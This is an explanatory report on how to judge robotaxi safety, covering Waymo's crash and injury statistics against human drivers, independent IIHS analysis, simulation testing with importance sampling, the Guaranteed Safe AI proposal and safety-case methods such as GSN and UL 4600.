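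The uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes almost entirely from the smaller of the two crash counts. Waymo calculates that once the human data exceed 100 million miles, adding more makes hardly any difference. Some people object that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive, but that gap does not weaken the comparison.

The way Waymo counts human drivers' crashes matters more. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and those reductions are just as large.

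Results from smaller subsets of the data are less certain. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected from human drivers, but the difference could be due to chance. It had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta and reports a 100% reduction there. But human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and none about 15% of the time.

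About half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another. The reduction for this type is 48%, much smaller than for crashes at junctions. A car that drives well can avoid turning in front of oncoming traffic, but it has less control over whether a distracted driver hits it from behind.

### Insurance claims

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims involving Waymo's vehicles with those involving human drivers. People make these claims when they hold a vehicle's owner responsible for damage or injury, whether or not anyone called the police. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims for Waymo's vehicles and no bodily injury claims.

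The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

The comparison with newer cars helps to answer the worry that the improvement comes from modern safety equipment rather than the computer driver. But liability claims reflect blame as well as harm. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* points out that courts may take years to settle responsibility, and that an injured pedestrian may lack an insurer or lawyer to press the case against a large company. A low claim rate is therefore better evidence when the count of all crashes, whoever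 caused them, is also low.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded duplicates, crashes on private property, and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred, which left 736.

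Many of these crashes were too minor for a human driver to report. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They judged that 22% of the crashes were, or might be, serious enough to report to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

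The judgements are subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance, so to reverse it, the researchers would have had to dismiss about 139 serious crashes by mistake. The study is not fully independent, because its mileage data come from Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues also tested the suspicion that automated cars brake unexpectedly and cause other people to run into them. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, and Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Waymo's cars may still brake unexpectedly at times, but overall they have not had the doubling of rear-end crashes that Koopman and Widen imagined for a hypothetical fleet.

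The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but there was little data. The two analyses seem to differ widely for San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes.

Part of the difference may come from the benchmark. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study that found that after the commercial launch, human drivers in the areas Waymo served had a crash rate over 30% higher than the county average. Waymo's method is reasonable, since it would be unfair to compare a car in a busy city centre with drivers in the suburbs. But the two analyses also count different kinds of crash, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to location.

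### Other operators

No other American operator has a comparable record. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, 10 for Amazon's Zoox and 10 for all remaining companies. Converting these counts into crash rates would require each company's mileage. *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025) reports that Baidu's Apollo Go service in China had covered 240 million kilometres by October 2025. That is about 150 million miles, similar to Waymo's total at the time, but a regulator cannot judge safety from it without a count of crashes over the same distance.

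Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared two operators in San Francisco using about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Those are enough miles to compare minor collisions but far too few to compare serious ones.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the share of crashes of each type. Jang used a language model to classify the federal reports and compared the results with a national sample of police records. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When a driverless car was in a serious rear-end crash, it was usually the car in front. This was still true when Waymo was excluded, though few cases remained.

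A company could have this mix of crashes and still crash more often than people do, so Jang's result cannot replace a crash rate. It does show how analysts could misread the federal data. Operators had only their own vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed towing in 159. A fleet operator may tow a lightly damaged car because the car can't resume driving itself, so an analyst who treats every tow as a sign of a severe crash will overstate the severity of robotaxi crashes.

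### Deaths

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. At the 2024 US rate, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths over 271 million miles. Zero deaths over that distance would have been just enough to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, but Waymo's record now includes deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported in January that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either.

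Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths gives Waymo a worse record than the average American driver. Waymo's two deaths in 127 million miles work out to one every 64 million, compared with about one every 80 million nationally. But this calculation counts each death in full against Waymo's miles alone, while the national figure counts each death once against the miles of all vehicles. Applying Raifman's method to every driver would count a death in a three-vehicle crash three times, once for each vehicle.

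Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. One crash involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share is 1/3 + 1/7, or about 0.47 deaths. He calls this roughly comparable to his figure of 0.63 for human drivers over 100 million miles. But 0.63 is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash over that distance. The number to compare with 0.47 is the average number of fatal crashes they would have, which is 1.0 on his assumption of one per 100 million miles.

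On a like-for-like count, Waymo's record looks better than the human average, but one more fatal crash could change that. Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and 5.7 per 100 million miles. Koopman is right that there is too little data to say what the long-term rate will be.

Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that in early 2035, or sooner if it keeps growing. If its cars have one-fifth as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, about 525 million miles would probably be enough to show they are safer, and Waymo could reach that late in 2027. Showing this would take longer if human drivers on the same city streets kill fewer people per mile than the national average.

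Until then, the claim that Waymo prevents deaths has to be inferred from data on serious injuries. The inference is plausible because the same high-speed impacts cause both. But the ratio of deaths to injuries may differ for robotaxis. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, suspects that fewer robotaxi passengers wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier. A rare software fault could also kill several people without first appearing in the injury figures.

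### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its cars' effect on safety today. It would also like to compare them with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody can calculate those drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. British officials will face the same problem when they try to calculate a crash rate for careful and competent drivers.

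For injuries, Waymo's advantage is large enough that its cars probably beat any benchmark a regulator is likely to choose. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% against the average driver to 64% against careful drivers. Careful drivers would have to be between five and six times as safe as average to match Waymo. A fleet with a 20% advantage over the average driver could easily lose it under a stricter benchmark.

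Liu objected that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, whereas people also drive on faster roads. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, so avoiding them does not make its cars look safer. But the published comparison does not measure how safely they drive on freeways, which they now use. Waymo's cities also have hardly any snow, and it cannot match the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

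### Software that changes

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that a future update could turn the cars into a "death machine", and that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update might be to blame. Waymo did not directly address her suggestion, but said it tests every major update thoroughly before release.

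Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine versions when they study safety technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often pool several manufacturers' systems. Waymo adds that dividing the miles into small portions would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair when the aim is to measure the fleet's record so far, but a passenger wants to know how safe the current version is.

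If the mile count restarted with every software update, measuring the death rate would be impossible because no version would be in use long enough. Measuring the injury rate would still be quite practical. Waymo drives nearly 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, its cars would have about 15 injury crashes at the human rate and two or three at their own average rate. An update that made the whole fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore probably show in the figures within about a week of driving, once the reports came in. People would get hurt in the meantime, which is one reason to try an update on a few cars first.

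The long-term figures offer some reassurance. Jang notes that an earlier Waymo study found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the latest figure is 82%. A large and lasting deterioration would have lowered the average, but a brief one, or one that affected only an unusual situation such as a stopped school bus, might not have.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi has no driver to injure, and Koopman notes that around half of Waymo's miles in California are without passengers. He imagines an ordinary taxi that carries only the driver half the time and the driver and one passenger the other half, an average of 1.5 people. Without the driver, the average is 0.5, so he would expect a third as much harm to people inside a robotaxi even if it crashed just as often.

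Jang's data support the concern. There was no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. The 28% rises to 44% when only driverless cars with someone inside are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

Waymo answers that its injury figures include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The second point is persuasive because empty seats can't explain the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment, which is 82%, the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

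A correction leads to a similar conclusion. If all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as the crashes in Jang's sample that had a passenger aboard, its injury rate would rise by a little over half, and the reduction would be about 72%. The correction is imprecise because cars with passengers may take different routes, at different times, from empty cars.

Empty miles also matter for the choice of unit. If half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger, its injury crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is twice the published rate. That would still be about 64% below the average for human-driven vehicles. The rate per passenger-carrying mile is fairer for someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, which rarely travels empty.

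### Remote staff

Waymo's cars sometimes send requests for help to remote staff. Cummings argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information on "the nature of human babysitting". The journalist Junko Yoshida adds that outsiders don't know how many staff there are per car, where they work or what criteria companies use to hire them. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has audited the programme and found that it meets industry best practice.

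The crash rate is still a valid measure of how safe the cars and staff are together. It shows how safe passengers were with the help available at the time, but not how safe they would be if each worker covered twice as many cars, or if every car called for help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. A company that wants to rely on its past record while reducing its staff per car would have to show that the cars now need less help. To check this, a regulator would need to know how often the cars ask for help, how quickly someone answers, and what happens when nobody does.

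### New cities

Human crash rates differ between cities. On Waymo's adjusted figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company therefore cannot assume that its crash rate in one city, or its percentage advantage over human drivers there, will be the same in another.

Waymo argues that its favourable results on the road support its process for deciding when a system is ready, and so give confidence in that process when the company expands. There is some support for this in the fact that injury crashes are between 65% and 90% less frequent than for human drivers in all five cities, even though the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco are very different. In Austin, where IIHS found no improvement in its small sample, Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles.

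These cities still have a lot in common, including driving on the right, American road markings and mild winters. Waymo also chose which cities to operate in. A good record in five of them is evidence about a sixth, similar city, but much weaker evidence about London or Oslo.

Once a company starts operating in a new city, it can at least check quickly whether its vehicles are still safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo had about seven injury crashes over 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had 56. The hypothetical fleet would cover that distance in about two months, so the company could detect a lost advantage from injury crashes long before it could from deaths.

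### Harm without contact

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a stopped robotaxi forces two other cars to swerve into each other. Police records list only vehicles that were part of the collision, so including these crashes would count more types of crash for Waymo than for other drivers. The comparison does include crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road.

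This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves some harm unmeasured on both sides. Human drivers also cause crashes and drive away, and the standard data can't show whether robotaxis do so more often. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes to which their cars allegedly contributed, even without contact, so analysts could at least count the no-contact crashes separately. They would still miss harm that involves no crash, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the power cut.

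Robotaxis could also raise the number of crashes by adding traffic. Waymo says that, with a reduction of over 80% in crashes per mile, it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase, which it considers unrealistic. The margin is larger than that when its cars replace human-driven ones, because at 18% of the human injury rate, five and a half robotaxi miles do about as much harm as one mile in an ordinary car. But this offset disappears if the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home, and crashes per mile don't measure how often that happens.

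## Testing in simulation and proving properties of a model

Road tests take years and expose people to the dangerous faults they are meant to find. In a simulator, engineers can stage the same near miss a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and repeat the tests after every software update. But a simulator that only imitates ordinary traffic needs as many miles as a road test to measure a death rate. That means hundreds of millions of miles, almost all of them uneventful.

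### Making rare events common

Engineers avoid this problem with *importance sampling*. They make dangerous events more frequent in the simulator, then correct the result. Suppose that on any given mile there is a one-in-a-million chance that another driver cuts in sharply ahead of one of the invented taxis, and that the taxi crashes in one in ten of these cases. This crash would happen about once every 10 million miles. Without importance sampling, engineers would have to simulate 100 million miles to see about ten.

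Now the engineers make the cut-ins 1,000 times more frequent, or one every 1,000 miles. Over 100,000 simulated miles, the taxi meets about 100 cut-ins and crashes about ten times. Because the cut-ins were 1,000 times too frequent, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The ten crashes count as 0.01 crashes in 100,000 miles, so the engineers get the right rate, one crash every 10 million miles, from a thousandth of the driving.

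In general, after n simulated drives,

crash rate per drive ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if drive *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive in natural traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered traffic. The ratio P/q is the weight, which is a thousandth in the example. If engineers alter many decisions in one drive, they have to multiply the ratios for all of them. The weights can then vary so much that a few crashes dominate the average, so it is better to alter one vehicle at a few critical moments.

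The method gives the right average as long as every crash that could happen in natural traffic can also happen in the altered traffic. But "natural traffic" here means a model of traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the model contains no floods, P is zero for every drive with a flood, so floods add nothing to the estimate.

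The best-known application to cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by Feng, Sun and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a neural network to decide when one nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, while all the others drove as people do in recorded traffic. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and reward, failed at a similar task because so few moments involved danger. The researchers therefore discarded the uneventful moments, over 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

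In the main experiment, a simulated car repeatedly drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 6 million drives. Estimating such a rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. In the altered traffic the car crashed about once in 310 drives, and 91,000 drives gave the same precision, about 2,100 times fewer. To check the method, the researchers also ran 234 million drives in natural traffic. The weighted results from the altered traffic agreed with the results of those drives on the rate, types and severity of crashes.

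Feng and colleagues then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million. From all these results, they claimed that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The top of that range rests on a calculation because 25 million test runs are too many to drive. They also call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same average as simulation in their own model of natural traffic.

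### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. A learning program controls conditions such as other vehicles, pedestrians and sensor errors. It gains points for causing a collision and loses points for each improbable event it introduces.

The penalty matters because a program that is rewarded only for crashes finds improbable ones. In a side experiment, Feng and colleagues used only this reward to train a network that controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car. In one crash, three of those vehicles boxed the car in. Engineers learn little from a crash that requires three drivers to act together. If each driver's move has a probability of one in 1,000 and the moves are independent, all three together have a probability of one in a billion. A single mistake with a probability of one in 100,000 is 10,000 times more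 likely, so adaptive stress testing would reward it more.

A search that finds a failure gives engineers a specific fault to fix, but it doesn't show how often the car will fail, and a search that finds none doesn't show that the car is safe. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that such searches often work poorly when many road users move at once and tend to rely on a few hand-chosen quantities. Its proposed method alters vehicles' entire paths and penalizes departing too far from normal traffic.

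### A driving test in simulated traffic

Henry Liu, who worked on the *Nature* paper, has since helped to propose an independent driving test that uses importance sampling. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which combines set manoeuvres at several levels of difficulty with whole trips through simulated traffic in which other drivers make dangerous mistakes more often than usual.

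*Part II* (2026) of the study tested Autoware, which passed 6 of 14 manoeuvres. Autoware never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere it hit them in 79% of runs. The study used mostly difficult cases, so this is not the rate to expect on a real street. On the simulated trips, Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Almost any test would show that a system with this crash rate is unsafe, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a car that crashes about as often as human drivers do. The test was also slow, taking 936 hours on cloud servers to run about 3,500 laps.

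The trips were more useful for finding faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware tried to plan a path around it and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a set manoeuvre would probably have missed it. The developers have since fixed the fault. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through, a limitation already documented in its manual.

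### Comparison with an always-attentive driver

A simulated crash rate does not show whether a person could have avoided the crashes, so Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its reaction time, which Waymo fitted to recordings of real drivers, depends on how suddenly the danger develops. Nobody is this attentive all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

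In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. A simulated Waymo car replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 cases, it had to brake or swerve urgently. It prevented 12 of these crashes (75%), while a model of an attentive driver prevented 10 (62.5%). Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the driver model reduced it by 84%.

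A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. Waymo's software also had a lower risk of serious injury than the model in every case, which is stronger evidence. The model starts from the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of careful driving before the emergency. Waymo (2022) reports that its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early for a car that was about to turn. All these results come from Waymo's own simulator, though the company's injury record on real roads is consistent with them.

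Waymo also uses the model as an acceptance criterion, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Waymo sorts scenarios into groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the software must cause no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model. When the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, Waymo gives the model a faster reaction, which makes the criterion stricter.

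This is one way to turn "careful and competent" into something engineers can test. However, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated chance of a skilled, attentive driver preventing a collision depends strongly on the choice of driver model. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead of a car doing 25 miles an hour. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops about two metres short of the pedestrian. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes 1.6 seconds to react hits the pedestrian at about 18 miles an hour. An analyst who used the second driver as the standard would excuse a taxi for a collision that the first driver would have avoided.

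Waymo's comparison does not produce a crash rate either, because it does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues leave the search for unknown hazards to Waymo's other methods.

### New situations or new arrangements of old ones

Programmers write the rules of a traditional simulator by hand, whereas a learned simulator infers from recordings how traffic moves or what a street looks like. GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, generates driving video from earlier video, written descriptions and the car's actions. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such systems look realistic but often simulate road users' behaviour inaccurately. The longer a simulation runs, the more often something behaves oddly or breaks the laws of physics. Many learned traffic models also cover only short periods, such as eight seconds.

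TeraSim, the simulator that Liu and colleagues used to test Autoware, is designed to uncover "unknown unsafe events". Its users define each kind of dangerous behaviour by a trigger, an action and a probability. A rear-end collision, for instance, might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower. Although users specify these behaviours in advance, the way they combine and the car's response can still be new. For example, Autoware's developers did not know about the roundabout fault, even though it is well known that drivers edge into roundabouts.

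More recent generators also build scenarios from known elements. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates more dangerous versions of 500 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to invent layouts for a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles without hitting obstacles. One model proposed a layout, another criticised it, and the results of each simulation guided the next proposal. Over 512 layouts, the robot failed more often than it did on random layouts, especially when obstacles were packed around its starting point. But the language models covered less of the range of possible layouts than random generation did, and they usually chose the maximum number of tiles and obstacles.

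Hodge and colleagues describe these failures as unknown hazards that their method has made known. That is fair for the robot's behaviour, but every layout consisted of listed objects in a fixed format. When the researchers removed the description of the environment from the instructions, the language model produced obstacles larger than the rules allowed, which they treated as an error. In a real warehouse, an unexpectedly large object could be the hazard that the engineers had missed.

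A language model could suggest something missing from a company's catalogue, such as wet concrete, because people have written about it. Engineers would still have to work out how wet concrete appears in the car's sensor data, what it does to the wheels, and how often the fleet will encounter it. A video generator might also combine things that no car has recorded together, but without evidence from real streets, nobody would know whether the scene was realistic or how much weight to give it.

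The central objection to relying on simulation is that a simulator contains only what engineers put into it or what it learned from data, so a low simulated failure rate is little evidence about hazards missing from both. Feng and colleagues modelled road layouts and moving vehicles but left out weather, roadworks and traffic signs, so their method could not have revealed Waymo's problems with floods or construction zones. A simulator built from the invented company's log would lack the unlisted kinds of event that the company's fleet meets about 600 times a year.

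### Checking a simulator against the world

The UN regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. The most direct check is to run the same software through the same event on a test track and in the simulator, and see whether the outcomes match. Waymo does this, and it builds many of its simulations from sensor data its cars recorded on a track, so the software has to handle realistic noise. Engineers can then change the speed or position of the other vehicles to make the event more dangerous. For events too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those at high speed or involving trams, Waymo has to simulate the sensor data as well, and a match on the track is weaker evidence that these simulations are credible.

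Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against crash statistics. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was close to the real mix in the city of Ann Arbor. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator to behave this way. They gave each simulated driver a small chance of ignoring a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjusted the chances of different human errors until the crashes resembled real ones. The match therefore shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a driverless car. The researchers also had no real data with which to compare the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times.

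They also gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it, both in the simulator and in the track tests with virtual traffic. The two kinds of test produced similar kinds of crashes, but neither could reveal a failure to see or recognise something. Such tests would have missed the fault in Uber's software in Tempe, which repeatedly misclassified a woman pushing a bicycle. In a separate demonstration, a Tesla used its own sensors to respond to a dummy car and a dummy child, and passed all ten cases. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that such tests are feasible, since ten cases are far too few to establish how safe the car is.

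A company could test its simulator more rigorously by using it to predict the injury rate in a new city, publishing the prediction before launch, and comparing it with the actual rate over the first few million miles. Nobody could have tuned the simulator to match crashes that had not yet happened. Even a correct prediction would mainly confirm that the simulator models common hazards well, because rare ones would hardly affect the rate.

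### Guaranteed safe AI

Simulation checks a sample of cases, but a mathematical proof can cover every case in a model. Suppose the invented company limits its taxis to 15 miles an hour beside parked cars. It assumes that a taxi reacts within half a second and can always brake at 3.5 metres per second squared or more. The taxi then needs at most 9.8 metres to stop. This proves that it will stop in time for any pedestrian who steps out at least 12 metres ahead, so those cases need no further testing. On ice, the proof would still be valid but its assumption about braking would be false, so the taxi might not stop in time.

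Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of potentially dangerous AI to provide guarantees of this kind. Their proposal has three components:

- *A world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In the taxi example, it contains the assumptions about reaction time and grip.
- *A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The researchers would ideally have society choose the underlying limits on risk through collective deliberation.
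- *A verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The researchers rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models run from level 0, which has no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and the researchers think a strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where engineers know how much of the range of possible situations they have left unchecked. Increasing the number of random tests is not enough to reach that level.

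For a driverless car, they suggest a ranked set of driving rules as the specification and a world model that includes other road users, the weather and the car itself. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential safety rules that depend on weaker assumptions.

One objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its world model, and the real world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, among other things, that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

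This formula is correct, but using it requires knowing ε. If each mile driven by the invented fleet counts as one step and the model is wrong on one mile in a billion, there is a 95% chance that the model holds for the fleet's whole year of 50 million miles. If it is wrong on one mile in a million, the chance is practically zero. To show by driving that the model is wrong no more than once in a billion miles, the fleet would have to cover 3 billion miles without finding an error, which would take 60 years. The formula is pessimistic because most errors in the model would not hurt anyone, but a company that wanted to make a stronger safety claim would have to show which errors were harmless.

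They also suggest that the model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier can then check that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. This makes the proof more robust but the system less useful. For example, the taxi can hardly pass anyone at normal speed if the range includes a pedestrian jumping off the pavement at the last moment, but the guarantee does not cover that case unless the range includes it.

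Another reply is that if a very capable AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to build accurate models of the world. This argument may hold for such systems, but it does not help with driverless cars. A taxi that drives into a flood is dangerous because it understands its surroundings poorly.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They point out, for example, that a good record on the road may no longer predict how safe a car is if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars. The same change would falsify a world model that assumed the old behaviour, but engineers could find that assumption in the model and have the car monitor whether it still holds, which they could not do for an assumption they did not know they had made.

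So far, guarantees of this kind exist mainly for narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues cite proofs about collision avoidance in robots, drone controllers, and medical device software. In 2024 they wrote that proving even simple properties of ordinary software took highly specialised labour, and they proposed training AI to do much of it. AI that writes proofs quickly reduces the labour needed for verification, but it cannot learn from mathematics alone how people in a particular city cross the road.

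A company can still prove useful things about the taxi itself. It could prove that the software never commands a speed above 15 miles an hour when it has detected parked cars alongside, though whether that is slow enough depends on the street.

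## Writing the safety case

A count of injuries, a simulated crash rate and a proof about braking are different kinds of evidence, and nobody can simply add them up. In a safety case, a company sets out how they fit together and why it thinks they are enough.

### The parts and how to draw them

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. One claim about the invented taxis might be that a taxi passing parked cars stops in time for anyone who steps out at least 12 metres ahead. The *evidence* might be braking tests on a wet track and a proof that the software never commands more than 15 miles an hour beside parked cars. The *argument* is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim, in this case a calculation that a taxi at that speed stops in 9.8 metres. The *context* is the setting in which the claim applies, such as the city and the software version. The *assumptions*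 are what the writers rely on without proving, such as the road's grip.

No single test could support the claim that the taxis are acceptably safe in the city, so the writers divide that claim into narrower ones, and divide those again, until they have direct evidence for each. Wagner and Carlan (2024) note in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that these arguments are usually inductive, meaning that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A reader has to check whether the premises are true and whether, if true, they support the conclusion strongly enough.

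Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In *goal structuring notation* (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, or "goal". A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing it into smaller goals, and a circle at the bottom refers to a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions have their own symbols at the side, and a small diamond marks a goal that the writers have not yet supported. The other common notation, *claims, arguments, evidence* (CAE), has only three kinds of box, one for each word in its name. Writers use the argument box to justify the step from the evidence, or from narrower claims, to the claim above. GSN makes assumptions easier to find, while CAE draws more attention to the reasoning at each step.

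British chemical plants had to produce written safety reports in the 1980s. The practice spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and this became law in 1992. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) credits Tim Kelly of York with developing the modern concept later in the 1990s. It rejects an "implicit" safety case that exists only in engineers' heads, because a safety case has to be a documented argument.

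A safety case suits new technology because a regulator can examine a company's reasoning before anyone knows enough to write detailed rules. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, recommended safety cases for low-speed automated vehicles for this reason.

### What the main frameworks add

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, mainly guards against omissions by listing topics that a safety case must address. Wagner and Carlan compare its prompts to the question "Have you considered this?" The standard also requires companies to work out how each change to the system affects the argument, but leaves them free to choose their own design and form of argument. The prompts are useful, as the one about wildfires showed, but they were written in advance, so they cannot cover everything that will happen in a city.

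York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, deals with a single learned component, such as the software that recognises pedestrians. Engineers establish what the vehicle needs from the component and turn this into measurable requirements. They then justify, in turn, the data, training, testing and installation in the vehicle. HORIBA MIRA, which worked with York, recommends a similar process. Auditors would check, for instance, whether the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

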